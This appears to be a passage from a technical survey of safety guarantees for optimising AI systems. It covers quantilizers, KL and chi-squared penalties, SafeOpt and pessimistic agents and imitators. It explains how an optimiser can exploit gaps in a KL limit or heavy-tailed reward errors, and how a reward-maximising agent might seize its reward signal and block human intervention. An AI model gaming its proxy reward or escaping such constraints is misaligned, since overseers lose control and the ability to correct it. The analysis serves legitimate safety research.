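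Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, avoid the need for a human reference policy by sampling among states of the world. In their setting the agent can reach any state and stay there. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at most a share ρ of the states are corrupt, meaning that their observed reward may be wrong. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays. Everitt and colleagues also assume that good states are plentiful, so that at least a share 1 − δ of all states qualifies. Then

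chance of picking a corrupt state ≤ ρ/(1 − δ)

expected true reward ≥ δ × [1 − ρ/(1 − δ)]

The best choice is δ = 1 − √ρ, which makes the expected reward at least (1 − √ρ)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 6% of the maximum reward, whereas an agent that maximises observed reward can lose nearly all of it.

The protection depends on sampling among states rather than actions. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a good state and the many others all lead to a single corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that randomises over actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while an agent that picks one of the two states at random ends up there half the time. The safety of a uniform reference policy therefore depends on how the designer divides up the options.

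### Repeated choices

The factor 1/q applies to one decision. If a system quantilizes each of n decisions separately, and the total harm is the sum of harms from independent decisions, the factor is still 1/q. But some harms come only from a combination of actions, and the factor can then reach (1/q)^n. Suppose ten ordinary chemicals together make a poison, and on each of ten orders the reference policy picks the relevant chemical one time in ten. The reference policy buys the whole set once in ten billion runs, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 buys it every time if the proxy reward ranks those chemicals first.

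Quantilizing the whole plan at once restores the factor of 1/q but leaves much less room for improvement. A tenfold limit spread over ten decisions allows an average factor of only 1.26 per decision. Sampling among whole policies also has the weakness that Everitt and colleagues found when sampling among actions. When many policies pass through the same corrupt state, a random choice among the high-scoring policies will usually pick one of them. Everitt and colleagues define an agent whose candidate policies draw their reward from separate sets of states, but they say it needs too much data, memory and computation to be practical.

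A related worry is that a quantilizer might build a maximiser to do its work. MIRI answers that if the reference policy rarely delegates to maximisers, the quantilizer will rarely do so either. With q = 0.01, an act of delegation that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance under the quantilizer. *Embedded Agency* replies that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. This objection matters most for systems that write software agents as part of their job, because their reference policy delegates often.

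### What a KL limit allows

A q-quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference policy is ln(1/q), because it raises the probability of every action it might take by the same factor, 1/q. At q = 0.0067 the divergence is 5 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Other policies with the same divergence can have far larger probability ratios, because a limit on the average log ratio does not cap any single ratio.

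Suppose that the reference policy takes a disastrous action with probability ε. The smallest KL divergence for a policy that takes it with probability p is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − ε)]

If ε is one in a million, a policy with a KL budget of 5 nats can take the disastrous action 41% of the time, while the quantilizer with the same divergence takes it at most 0.015% of the time.

KL divergence gives absolute protection against actions that the reference policy never takes, because any policy that sometimes takes one has an infinite divergence. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) contrast this with a limit on total variation distance, the measure behind Buckman and colleagues' trivial penalty. They prove that under such a limit, the only actions that gain probability are those that maximise the proxy reward, even if the reference policy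 is a perfect copy of the trusted one. For instance, a limit of 1% lets a system put 1% of its probability on an action that the trusted policy would never take.

### A reference policy with small errors

A learned reference policy is unlikely to give unwanted actions a probability of exactly zero. Suppose it behaves like the trusted policy 99.5% of the time and spreads the other 0.5% over a set B of actions that the trusted policy never takes. It then gives each trusted action 0.995 times the trusted policy's probability. Its imitation loss, the average shortfall in log probability on trusted actions, is ln(1/0.995), or about 0.005 nats, which is excellent by the usual standard for imitation.

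Suppose that the actions in B have the highest proxy reward. They then fill half of the top 1%, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes them half the time. The bound on harm still holds relative to the learned policy, which takes them 0.5% of the time, since 100 times 0.5% is 50%. No finite factor gives such a bound relative to the trusted policy, because that policy never takes these actions.

A KL-regularised policy can take actions in B every time with a KL divergence of ln(1/0.005) = ln 200, or 5.3 nats, from the learned reference policy. Its divergence from the trusted policy is infinite. Whether training produces such a policy depends on the KL coefficient λ. The optimal policy weights each action by π_ref × exp(r̂/λ), so if actions in B score 1, all others score 0 and λ = 0.1, it takes actions in B 99.1% of the time.

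Even a well-trained model can produce the 0.5%. A Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform prior over how often the trusted policy acts in B, and then observes n decisions with no such action, assigns a probability of 1/(n + 2) to the next decision being one. After 198 decisions, that is 0.5%. Given the prior, this is the exact posterior probability, and it would be calibrated over many problems drawn from that prior. The probability shrinks with more data, but the KL penalty for always acting in B grows only as the logarithm of n + 2, from 5.3 nats after 198 decisions to 13.8 after a million.

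### Why closeness to an imitator does not carry over

Cohen and colleagues trace the problem to KL divergence not satisfying the triangle inequality, under which the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Imitation learning makes the trusted policy's divergence from the reference policy small, and the KL penalty does the same for the trained policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that both divergences can be below any positive ε while the trained policy's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite.

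In the proof, the trusted policy never takes a certain action, while the trained and reference policies both take it with probability ε/2 (for ε up to 1). The trained policy's KL divergence from the trusted policy is therefore infinite, but this need not mean much harm, since the trained policy is an exact copy of the reference policy and takes the action just as rarely. The danger comes when an optimiser raises that small probability, as it did with B.

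### Cohen and colleagues' theorem on unprecedented events

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator of trusted humans. The imitator gives every computable model of how the humans choose actions a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the program that computes the model. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as the humans act. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can run it. The imitator is the reference policy for an agent that maximises a utility function U, the proxy reward over the agent's whole history, subject to a limit on its total KL divergence from the imitator over its lifetime.

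Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the first message in some new format. Let K(·) be the length of the shortest program that computes something, and let v be any value below the highest that the agent could achieve by its own model of the world. The theorem states that when E first occurs, there is a policy with a value above v whose KL divergence from the imitator for the rest of the agent's life is less than a quantity that depends mainly on

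Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × probability of the history) + d

where d is a constant. The third term covers a number that the program needs in order to recognise a good enough policy. The proof gives a limit of Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. (The printed theorem has Δ/log 2, which is slightly weaker.)

The proof takes any program in the imitator's collection and builds a modified version that behaves like the original until E occurs. The modified program then searches for a policy π* with a value above v and follows it. The modification adds at most Δ bits, so the modified program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's prior weight. Data from before E cannot change the ratio between their weights, because the two programs make identical predictions until then.

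When E occurs, the modified programs together hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and all of them predict that the humans will now follow π*. For any sequence of later actions,

imitator's probability ≥ 2^(−Δ) × probability under π*

The log ratio between π* and the imitator is therefore at most Δ bits over the whole sequence, however long it is. In effect, the agent incurs a one-time KL penalty for switching to π* and can then follow it indefinitely, because the imitator learns to predict that behaviour.

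For example, suppose Δ is 1,000 bits, or 693 nats. A designer who allows an average of 0.01 nats per decision over a million decisions has set a lifetime budget of 10,000 nats. The agent can imitate humans until E occurs without using any of this budget, and then follow π* using less than a tenth of it. The bound does not depend on how safely the humans behaved.

The theorem shows that a policy can get high proxy reward within the KL budget, but concluding that such a policy is harmful requires a further premise. Cohen and colleagues assume that policies close to the maximum reward are dangerous, for example because an agent could get permanent maximal reward only by taking control of its own reward signal and preventing humans from intervening. If so, an optimiser that finds the best policy within a budget above Δ bits must choose a dangerous one. If some harmless policy also comes close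 to the maximum, the theorem does not imply that the agent will do harm.

### Why more data helps so slowly

The number of human actions the imitator has observed doesn't appear in Δ. More data can help only by including more of the simple events, so that the next unprecedented one takes a longer program to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in the last month of a person's life with the simplest in their second month. They also point out that self-driving cars still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

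They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Their proof uses the arrivals of particular time steps as the events. Each arrival is unprecedented, and some very late ones are simple to describe because some very large numbers have very short descriptions.

The agent might have to wait an extremely long time for such a step, but a milder version of the argument avoids this. A program can describe the step 2^k by storing only k, and the next power of two always arrives by the time the system's age has doubled. Around step one million, k is 20, which takes about 4.3 bits to store, plus a small overhead. Around step one trillion, k is 40, which takes about 5.3 bits. Squaring the amount of data therefore adds about one bit to Δ, which raises the KL penalty for switching by 0.7 nats.

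### How far the Solomonoff argument reaches

This failure occurs even though the imitator performs exact Bayesian inference and, if some program can compute how the humans behave, has the true model in its collection. The imitator keeps some probability on strange behaviour because its data cannot rule that behaviour out. This is reasonable as a prediction, but the KL penalty then allows the agent to behave that way. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when its plausible models disagree.

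It is unclear how much of this applies to neural networks. The proof requires the imitator to give some weight to every short program, and no theorem shows that a trained network does so. Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever's view that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. They regard Solomonoff induction as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and argue that its problems should worry people building increasingly careful and open-minded systems.

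The constant Δ could be large, because the program has to contain a planner, Bayes' rule and a description of the utility function. If that took 1,000 characters of code, Δ would be around 8,000 bits, or 5,500 nats. A budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation, with nothing carried over to the next, would be far below this. The theorem is therefore more relevant to long-lived agents with large total budgets than to a chatbot that starts afresh each time.

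But a real system may not need such a large budget. Training can search for a behaviour in advance, so the imitator only has to assign some probability to the behaviour that training finds, and many undesirable behaviours are very simple. In an experiment with the language model Mixtral, Cohen and colleagues found that a smaller budget was enough to allow one such behaviour.

### Heavy-tailed errors in the proxy reward

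A KL penalty can fail because of errors in the proxy reward, even when the reference policy is perfectly safe. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error, and examines how the result of optimizing U under a KL penalty depends on the distribution of X under the reference policy.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(sx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every s > 0. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any reward level and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average proxy reward above that level and a KL divergence from the reference policy below that limit. Such a policy copies the reference policy nearly all the time and very rarely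 takes an action with an extremely high proxy reward.

Suppose a policy exceeds a score of t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. This raises the average score by at least 10 for any large t. The table compares the KL divergence for a heavy tail, where the reference policy exceeds t with probability 1/t², and for a light tail, where that probability is e^(−t).

| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds t | KL with tail 1/t² | KL with tail e^(−t) |
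|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can make the KL divergence arbitrarily small by targeting rarer and more extreme scores, while with the light tail the divergence stays near 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that in light-tailed cases a limit on KL divergence always limits the gain in average score. For normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation s, a standard inequality gives

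average overestimate ≤ s × √(2 × KL)

With s = 1 and a budget of 5 nats, the average overestimate is at most 3.2. Designers hope for this kind of protection from a KL penalty.

If the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, but a true reward no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result applies to language models trained on human feedback, where the score depends only on the finished text. But if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the true reward grows without limit as the KL coefficient shrinks towards zero.

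The same division appears for a rule that accepts any action with a proxy reward above a threshold, which is how a quantilizer behaves as q shrinks. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold brings the average true reward back to the reference policy's level. "Catastrophic" therefore means that optimising the proxy gains nothing over the reference policy, and real harm requires errors that tend to occur together with bad outcomes.

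Training may not find such policies, even though they exist. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training with a fixed KL coefficient lets both the reward and the divergence grow. They consider the bad outcome likely if developers cap the divergence at a finite value, because making rare exploits more extreme then raises the reward without increasing the divergence.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with both models and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random text. Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched directly for high-scoring text. A policy that 1% of the time used the best sequence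 they found would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

These results make unlimited scores at negligible KL divergence unlikely for these two models. The results are weaker evidence about the error X, because Kwa and colleagues measured U but could not measure V. They acknowledge that U can be light-tailed while X and V are both heavy-tailed, but consider this unusual. It would happen if a reward model gave ordinary scores to the rare disasters that safety schemes exist largely to prevent, because the very low true rewards and very large overestimates would cancel out.

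Independence is also a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues expect it to fail in practice. In the example with B, the proxy reward never exceeds 1, so its tail is as light as possible. The KL-regularised policy still takes actions in B 99.1% of the time, because the errors are concentrated on actions the trusted policy avoids.

### χ² regularisation and data coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from a quantity that developers can estimate more easily than the tail, the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's own answers:

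ε² = average of (r̂ − r)² under π_ref

where r is the true reward. They combine it with a measure of data coverage, the average probability ratio under the policy π that the system might adopt:

C = average of π/π_ref under π

If π equals the reference policy, C is 1. If π always takes an action that the reference policy takes 1% of the time, C is 100. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects the two quantities:

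average error under π

= average of (π/π_ref) × |r̂ − r| under π_ref

≤ √(average of (π/π_ref)² under π_ref) × ε

= ε√C

A policy can therefore have a limited average error even if the reward model is badly wrong on some actions. For a q-quantilizer, C is 1/q, so its average error is at most ε/√q, which is 0.5 when ε = 0.05 and q = 0.01. The earlier bound of c/q could be as large as 5 for the same values, because it uses only the average error and covers the case where all of it falls on the top 1% of actions.

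Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a loss of this order. For any algorithm, and any C of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, there is a problem with a mean squared error of at most ε² and a comparison policy with coverage no worse than C, such that

true reward of the comparison policy − true reward of the algorithm ≥ ¼ε√C

With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, the unavoidable loss is 0.125. An action that the reference policy takes 1% of the time can have an error of 0.5 and contribute only 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 to the mean squared error, which equals ε². The average doesn't show which rare action has that error or in which direction, so any algorithm must risk either choosing an overrated action or passing over an underrated one. More computing power doesn't help, because the missing information is about the true reward.

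To match this limit, Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a penalty on C itself:

maximise average r̂ − β × ½(C − 1)

The quantity C − 1 is the Pearson χ² divergence, which also appeared in the analysis of conservative Q-learning. The resulting policy has the form

π(x) = π_ref(x) × max{0, (r̂(x) − κ)/β}

where the constant κ makes the probabilities add up to one. An action's probability grows in proportion to its score above κ, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. Huang and colleagues sample from an approximation of this policy by drawing many answers from the reference policy and accepting each with a suitable probability. With enough draws, their bound on the loss is, up to a constant factor,

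ε√C + βC + ε²/β

where C belongs to the policy used for comparison. Setting β = ε/√C makes the three terms equal, and the total then matches the unavoidable loss up to a constant. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a KL penalty can fail to achieve this guarantee whatever its coefficient.

The right β depends on ε and C, which the designer may not know. If the designer's estimate of ε is ten times too small, the three terms become 10, 1 and 100 times the estimated ε√C, for a total of 111 instead of the 30 that the right β would give. This makes the guarantee 3.7 times weaker, and an estimate that is ten times too large weakens it by the same factor. Either error has a much milder effect than halving σ in the entropic formula.

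Best-of-N sampling, a common alternative, has no separate setting for caution. It makes no answer more than N times as likely as under the reference policy, so its average error is at most ε√N. But N must also be large enough for the samples to include a good answer. Huang and colleagues prove that because N affects both, the method's loss can shrink only as ε^(2/3), even with the best N. Reducing ε a thousandfold may reduce this loss only a hundredfold, while the χ² method's loss falls a thousandfold if C stays the same.

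The example with B shows how the penalties differ when the reference policy is slightly wrong. Actions in B again score 1 and all others score 0. The factor of ½ in the χ² penalty makes it agree with KL divergence for small departures from the reference policy, so it is fair to compare them at the same coefficient.

| Policy | Setting | How often it takes actions in B |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | – | 0% |
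| Learned reference policy | – | 0.5% |
| χ² penalty | β = 0.1 | 5.5% |
| Quantilizer | q = 0.01 | 50% |
| KL penalty | λ = 0.1 | 99.1% |

More data also helps more under a χ² penalty than under a KL penalty. If the Bayesian learner has observed n decisions and none were in B, the χ² penalty for always acting in B is (n + 1)/2, while the KL penalty is ln(n + 2). Increasing n from 198 to a million raises the χ² penalty from 99.5 to about 500,000.

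In the setting of Cohen and colleagues, the same proof would limit C only to 2^Δ, so it would no longer show that switching to π* adds little KL divergence. Quantilizing the agent's whole lifetime at once would also keep π* rare, since the imitator may give it a probability as low as 2^(−Δ) and a quantilizer can multiply that by at most 1/q. Quantilizing each decision separately protects much less. With q = 0.01 and Δ = 1,000 bits, the allowed factors of 100 per decision multiply to more than 2^1,000 after 151 decisions, and the agent can then follow π* if no single step is too improbable.

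The χ² penalty still starts from the learned reference policy. If actions in B do serious harm, raising their probability from 0.5% to 5.5% multiplies that harm by eleven, and the trusted policy would have caused none of it. A larger β brings the probability closer to 0.5%, but never below it as long as B has the highest proxy reward.

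## Theorems for safe exploration and worst-case planning

Some schemes use a stricter rule than a KL or χ² penalty, and allow an action only if every model that remains plausible predicts that the action is safe. This rule protects the system as long as at least one of those models correctly predicts the danger.

### How SafeOpt chooses what to try

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the SafeOpt algorithm. Engineers have since used it and its variants to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation. SafeOpt starts from a few settings known to be safe and must find better ones without ever trying a setting whose safety measure g is below the threshold h.

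It estimates g with Gaussian-process regression. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the function's values at settings x and x′ are correlated. A common kernel is the squared exponential, exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where d is the distance between the settings and the length scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which the function can change substantially. Bayes' rule then gives the exact estimate ĝ(x) and posterior standard deviation σ(x).

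However, σ depends only on the kernel, the assumed noise and where the trials were. After one noise-free trial at x₁, with a prior standard deviation of 1,

σ(x) = √(1 − k(x, x₁)²)

Neither this formula nor the general one for many trials includes the measured values. So even if the results vary far more than the kernel implies, σ stays the same unless someone changes the kernel.

In each round, SafeOpt takes four steps:

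1. It computes the band ĝ(x) ± bσ(x) for every setting and keeps only the part that lies inside all earlier bands. Let low(x) be the lower end of what remains.
2. It adds a setting x′ to the safe set if some x already in the set satisfies low(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h. The Lipschitz constant L is a known limit on how fast g can change.
3. Within the safe set, it finds the settings that might be the best, and those whose trial might allow it to add new settings.
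4. It tries whichever of these has the widest band.

If the band contains g at every setting in every round, then for each setting x′ that SafeOpt adds,

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ low(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h

SafeOpt therefore never tries an unsafe setting when this validity event holds. If the event has probability at least 1 − δ, the whole run has no unsafe trials with at least that probability. Some popular versions omit the Lipschitz step and judge each setting by its own band, but they also rely on the event holding.

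### A multiplier that makes the band valid

Even an exact posterior does not determine the right b. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out that σ(x) describes the uncertainty at one setting, while the guarantee concerns all settings and rounds together. The guarantee is also about one fixed function, whereas the posterior treats the function as a random draw from the prior. Most analyses of SafeOpt use the multiplier

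b = ‖g‖ + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Here R is the size of the measurement noise, and γ is the maximum information gain, the most that the trials so far could have revealed about g under any choice of locations. The first term, ‖g‖, is the norm of g in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that can be built from the kernel. If g is a weighted sum of bumps, Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), then ‖g‖² = Σ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs. Functions with large or abrupt changes have large norms.

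Suppose that R = 1, γ = 10, δ = 1% and ‖g‖ = 10, and that the regression assumes a noise variance of 1. Then b is 15.6. Reducing δ to 0.01% raises b only to 16.4. With δ still at 1%, b falls to 8.1 if the designer believes that the norm is 2.5. A designer can therefore ask for a hundred times fewer failures with only a small increase in b, but this means little if the assumed norm is wrong.

Fiedler and colleagues report that every SafeOpt implementation they know of uses a heuristic instead, typically setting b to 2, 3 or 4. This voids the guarantee, and in their simulations both a constant b and an underestimated norm led to unsafe trials. They also show how to replace γ with a quantity computed from the actual trial locations, which makes b practical to calculate, although the norm remains unknown.

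### Why safe data cannot reveal the norm

Suppose that a function g₀ has a norm of 2 and is close to zero at a point z, which lies four length scales outside the region that SafeOpt has explored. Now subtract a bump of height 5 centred on z:

g(x) = g₀(x) − 5k(x, z)

Inside the explored region, the two functions differ by at most 5e^(−8), or about 0.0017, which ordinary measurement noise would hide, even though the norm of g is √(4 + 25), or about 5.4. Only trials closer to the dangerous dip could show whether it exists.

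More generally, the smoothest function that fits the data has a norm no larger than the true function's, so its norm is a lower bound on the true one. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) says that, in general, finite data can provide only this lower bound. The bound rises as data accumulate, and the paper proposes estimating the true norm by extrapolating from how quickly the approximation error shrinks. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) also estimates the norm from data, with statistical guarantees. It proves that the resulting algorithm is safe and applies it to simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum. Since data alone cannot rule out the dip at z, any such guarantee must rest on a further assumption about which functions are plausible.

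Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to turn what they know about a machine into a limit on its norm. They prefer to base safety on limits on the slope and the noise, which engineers can interpret. Choosing a huge norm to be safe may make the band so wide that SafeOpt never leaves its starting set, and it is not obvious what counts as huge.

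### Wrong kernel settings

The formula for b also assumes that g belongs to the kernel's function space. This condition plays the role of realizability here, and it can fail even when the designer has chosen the right type of kernel. For a squared-exponential kernel, the squared norm is proportional to

∫ |G(ω)|² exp(ℓ²ω²/2) dω

where G(ω) is the strength of g at frequency ω. A single bump of width s has |G(ω)|² proportional to exp(−s²ω²), so the integral is finite only if ℓ < √2 × s. A designer who overestimates the length scale by 42% can thus leave the true function with an infinite norm, in which case the formula gives no finite b.

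A wrong length scale also distorts σ by different factors in different places. The table shows σ after one noise-free trial, with distances in units of the correct length scale.

| Distance from the trial | Correct σ | σ if the length scale is doubled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.795 | 0.470 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.95 |

Doubling b would correct the band close to the trial and make it almost twice as wide as necessary far away.

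When there are several settings to tune, a wrong length scale can cause the regression to rank the risks of different moves incorrectly. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tunes six settings of a motor controller with a kernel that allows a separate length scale for each. Suppose there are two settings, both with a correct length scale of 1, but the designer uses 3 for the first. Moving the first setting by 1 should give a σ of 0.795, and moving the second by 0.5 should give 0.470. The regression instead gives 0.324 for the first move and the correct 0.470 for the second, so the riskier move appears safer.

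In practice, engineers often adjust length scales during the run. Fiedler and colleagues note that theoretical guarantees for doing so are only slowly emerging.

### How one false bound enlarges later safe sets

Suppose h = 0, L = 2, and a setting x has a true safety value of 0.1. With an exact lower bound, SafeOpt adds settings within 0.05 of x. If the band is too narrow and its lower end is 0.6, SafeOpt adds all settings within 0.3 of x. The true value at that distance could be as low as 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5.

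The error can then spread, because the newly added settings can serve as starting points in the next round and their lower bounds come from the same regression with the same faulty σ. SafeOpt also keeps the highest lower bound it has computed for each setting and never removes a setting from the safe set. Later data may produce a band that lies entirely below an earlier one, which proves that one of them was wrong, but by then SafeOpt may already have made an unsafe trial.

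The search also favors settings where the band is most likely to fail. While expanding its safe set, the algorithm of Wang and colleagues tries the setting with the largest σ among those whose lower bound is barely above the threshold. This choice is the most informative one if the band is valid, but it leaves almost no margin for a band that is too narrow.

### An agent that plans for the worst plausible world

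SafeOpt considers one measurable function at a time. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that applies a similar rule to whole models of the world, which can include dangers its designers have not thought of. The agent starts with a countable collection of world-models, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step, it takes the most probable models until they cover all but a share η of the posterior. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

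For example, suppose four models have posterior weights of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. A novel plan is worth 0.9 in the first three and 0 in the fourth, while a familiar plan is worth 0.6 in all of them. The novel plan has the higher average value, 0.88. With η = 5%, the agent considers only the first three models and chooses the novel plan. With η = 1%, it considers all four and chooses the familiar one.

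An agent this cautious would explore very little, so Cohen and Hutter let it defer to a mentor, who then picks the action. To decide, the agent samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates how well the mentor would do. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring tends to zero, but they don't give a time limit for either.

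Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened and that a program can recognise within certain limits on computation. Let w be the prior weight of the true world-model. Let c be the prior weight, relative to w, of a variant that agrees with the true model until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Then

chance that the agent's own action is ever the first to cause E ≤ η/(cw)

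The proof first shows that the true model's weight rarely falls far. If μ(x) is the true probability of the next observation x, and ξ(x) is the average probability across all models, Bayes' rule changes the weight from w to wμ(x)/ξ(x). The average of its reciprocal is

Σ μ(x) × ξ(x)/(wμ(x)) = (1/w) × Σ ξ(x) ≤ 1/w

A positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So the true model's weight has at most a δ chance of ever falling to δw.

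The variant makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, so its weight remains c times the true model's. As long as the variant's weight is above η, it is in the agent's set, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent must then choose another action or defer. For the variant to leave the set, the true model's weight would have to fall to η/c, which happens with probability at most η/(cw).

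The theorem on unprecedented events also used a model that changes after E, but as an argument against the KL penalty. Here, such a model makes the agent avoid E. Nobody has to specify E in advance, because the collection already contains that model.

However, η must be extremely small. Suppose recognising E adds 100 bits to a world-model's program and each bit halves the prior weight, so c is 2^(−100). For a failure probability of 1%, η must be below 10^(−32) even if w is 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while at first so that the true model gains weight. This can raise w but doesn't change c, because the variant and the true model fit the data equally well until E happens.

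The theorem also allows the agent to bring E closer. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails with a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to favour heads. Let E be the moment when an observer becomes 99% sure that the choices are biased. With the mentor alone, E would probably never happen, but the agent's choices make it certain to happen eventually. The theorem still holds because a sufficiently pessimistic agent will usually let the mentor make the final choice that brings the observer to 99%.

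### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply worst-case reasoning to imitation. Their imitator keeps a posterior over models of a human demonstrator and ranks them by weight. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all higher-ranked models. The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it:

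ν(a) = minimum of ν′(a) over all models ν′ in the top set

These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the demonstrator for help with the remaining probability. If one model gives left 90% and right 10%, and another gives left 60% and right 40%, the imitator goes left 60% of the time, goes right 10% of the time and asks for help 30% of the time. Adding a third model that gives stopping 100% would make the imitator ask every time.

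Cohen and colleagues propose this imitator as the reference policy for a KL penalty, in place of the ordinary Bayesian imitator that lets an optimiser exploit its doubts. Suppose that the demonstrator's true policy μ is in the top set. Then ν(a) ≤ μ(a) for every action, and for any policy π,

KL(π‖ν)

= Σ π(a) log[π(a)/ν(a)]

≥ Σ π(a) log[π(a)/μ(a)]

= KL(π‖μ)

Every policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the demonstrator. The argument also applies to sequences of actions. If the demonstrator would never take an action, the imitator assigns it zero probability, and no finite budget allows it. An ordinary Bayesian imitator does not provide these guarantees.

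The imitator's action probabilities may add up to less than 1, which limits how closely a policy that always acts can match it. If they add up to 0.7, every such policy has a KL divergence from the imitator of at least ln(1/0.7) = 0.36 nats per decision, or 36 nats over a hundred such decisions. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimised policy refuse to act, ideally by asking for help.

### How small the cut-off has to be

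The true policy stays in the top set if its posterior weight never falls below α. By the argument about reciprocal weights, this has a probability of at least 1 − δ if

α < δ × prior weight of the true policy

Suppose the prior weight is 2^(−20), as it would be for one of about a million equally likely candidates. With δ = 0.01, α must be below about 10^(−8). A realistic model of a person would take far more than 20 bits to describe, and with 1,000 bits, α would have to be around 10^(−303). Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that they can offer no general guidance on estimating the prior weight.

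A smaller α admits more models, which leads to more disagreement and more requests for help. If θ is the probability of asking at each step, their limit on requests is

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ (number of actions) × α^(−3) × (24/prior weight + 12)

For ten actions and the values above, the right-hand side is about 3 × 10^32, so the theorem would allow the imitator to make a request at every step for longer than any real system could run. Even a small limit would permit endless requests at a decreasing rate. If θ is 1/√t at step t, the sum of cubes is 2.6, but the imitator makes about 2,000 requests in its first million steps.

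Another of their theorems puts an upper limit on the probability of a bad event when the imitator replaces the demonstrator. With the same values, this limit is below 100% only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below about e^(−66,000,000,000). The theorem therefore rules out events that the demonstrator would never cause, but it gives practically no protection against events that are merely very rare.

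These limits cover the worst case, and the imitator can do far better. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with 531,441 candidate models and α = 10^(−14). Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, or in about 4% of the steps where a client wanted a recommendation. No client ever quit. The limit on the sum of θ³ for this simulation is about 2 × 10^50. But the clients' tastes never changed and the true model was among the candidates, so the imitator soon ruled out most of the others through ordinary experience.

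Experience helps less when many models agree about ordinary situations and differ only in rare ones. A million models might make the same predictions throughout training and then disagree about an emergency. The data would leave their relative weights unchanged, so the true model might still have a weight of 2^(−20) when the emergency arises.

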